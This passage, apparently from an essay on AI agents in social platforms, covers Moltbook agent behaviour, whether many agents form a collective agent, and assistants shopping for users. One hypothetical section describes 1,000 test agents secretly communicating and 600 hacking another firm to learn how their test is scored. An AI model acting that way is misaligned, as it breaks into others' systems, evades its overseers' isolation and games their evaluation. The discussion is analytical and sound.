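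The first-day limits allowed an agent three posts and 20 comments. New agents then averaged 3.6 posts, which is over the limit, and less than half a comment. Comments were falling sharply across the site that week, so the limits probably explain only part of the change.

The checklist of 1 March told agents not to post just because it had been a while, and posts fell by almost half. This instruction is advice, although the researchers count it among the hard constraints. The checklist also made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, yet the original poster took part in 12.7 per cent of threads afterwards, compared with 13.1 per cent before. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, so agents may have started replying more later.

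The files clearly matter. Every posting example in them named the main forum, and 63 per cent of all posts ended up there, though much of this was automated cryptocurrency spam. But the site was growing and changing so fast that comparing one week with the next cannot isolate the effect of a rule. Moltbook could isolate it by sending the old file to half the agents and the new one to the rest.

Cristianini and colleagues would probably place many of these participants closer to Mechanical Turk workers than to YouTube viewers, because much of what they do comes from outside instructions. The company behind Moltbook can change its participants' behaviour by editing a file, which no video site can do with its viewers. But it still can't foresee the result. For example, spam rose after the verification puzzles were introduced.

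Moltbook is a poor candidate for an agent in its own right. Zerhoudi and colleagues did not identify any outcome that the site and its participants kept producing by new means when the old ones failed. Connecting large numbers of AI agents through forums and votes is not enough to produce a collective goal.

### If hundreds of agents joined one attack

Agents with separate tasks could still end up working together. Suppose a company tests 1,000 AI agents on computer security tasks and intends to keep them apart, but they all find a way to exchange messages. Then 600 of them break into another firm's computers together to find out how the company scores the test.

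This would be much closer to joint action than anything Zerhoudi and colleagues found on Moltbook. These agents would share what they learned, as Tomasello's hunters might and people who run to the same shelter in a storm would not.

But hunters remain separate agents, and these might too. Each agent could have its own reason to want to understand the scoring. The other 400 exchanged messages but did not join the attack, so the messages did not commit everyone to a common decision. Without more evidence, it would be better to describe them as many agents with similar aims who helped one another.

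The case for a single agent would be stronger if agents were found to give up points in their own tests to advance the shared effort, or to leave what they were doing to take over the work of agents that had dropped out. The company could test for the second behaviour by removing some agents from a sealed copy of the environment and seeing whether the rest took over their work.

### Assistants that act for one user

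Some AI agents use ordinary platforms to carry out tasks for a person. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) considers what happens when such an agent works only for its user and deals with several platforms at once. The paper is an argument about where the technology is heading and includes no experiments.

Suppose a woman needs a laptop. Each of three online shops has a record only of what she has bought there, and ranks laptops partly by how much they will earn the shop. Her AI assistant can have access to records of all her purchases. It can search all three shops for laptops that weigh less than 1.2 kilograms and run for 16 hours, then rank the results itself. If the shops send the results as plain data, they won't include the countdown clock meant to hurry her.

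This returns some control to the micro level, but Sun points out that the woman, her assistant and the shops have three different objectives. She wants a laptop she will be happy with, but may not be able to say what that means. The assistant tries to meet a list of requirements that stands in for her wishes, and the shops want to make sales. If she asks only for a reliable laptop for work, the assistant may buy the cheapest one with decent reviews, which she may find too heavy to carry. Shops can also write misleading product data to get past the assistant's checks, or use its detailed request to work out what she has been doing elsewhere.

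Sun expects assistants to matter mainly for purchases and bookings, where people care about the result, and less for entertainment such as films, which people want to watch for themselves. The woman with the dripping tap falls between these categories, because she visited a video site but wanted a working tap. An assistant could have fetched the three-minute guide and saved her an hour. The site would then have lost most of an evening's viewing, so the company has a good reason to keep such assistants out. Sun acknowledges that platforms may be reluctant to give them direct access.

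If the assistants do get in, the site will have to learn from their choices as well as people's. Li and colleagues warn that AI agents could pollute the data that recommender systems learn from. Suppose Ben's assistant opens a tiling video only because it is popular. The site will record this as evidence of Ben's taste and may therefore recommend the video to Anna.

Assistants might also make it easier for users to act together. The freelancers who put a rare symbol in their CVs had to recruit one another, but a company whose assistant has a million users could have every copy start following the same plan overnight. The users might know no more about the plan than Ben knew about his part in Anna's recommendations.

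Sun's assistant serves only its user because Sun defines it that way. A real assistant usually depends on a company that has to make money and may do so by accepting payments from shops. If a million people let the same assistant choose their laptops, manufacturers will start designing laptops to suit it, much as uploaders padded their videos to suit the ranking. The users will have gained some independence from the shops, but they will also have become part of another social machine.
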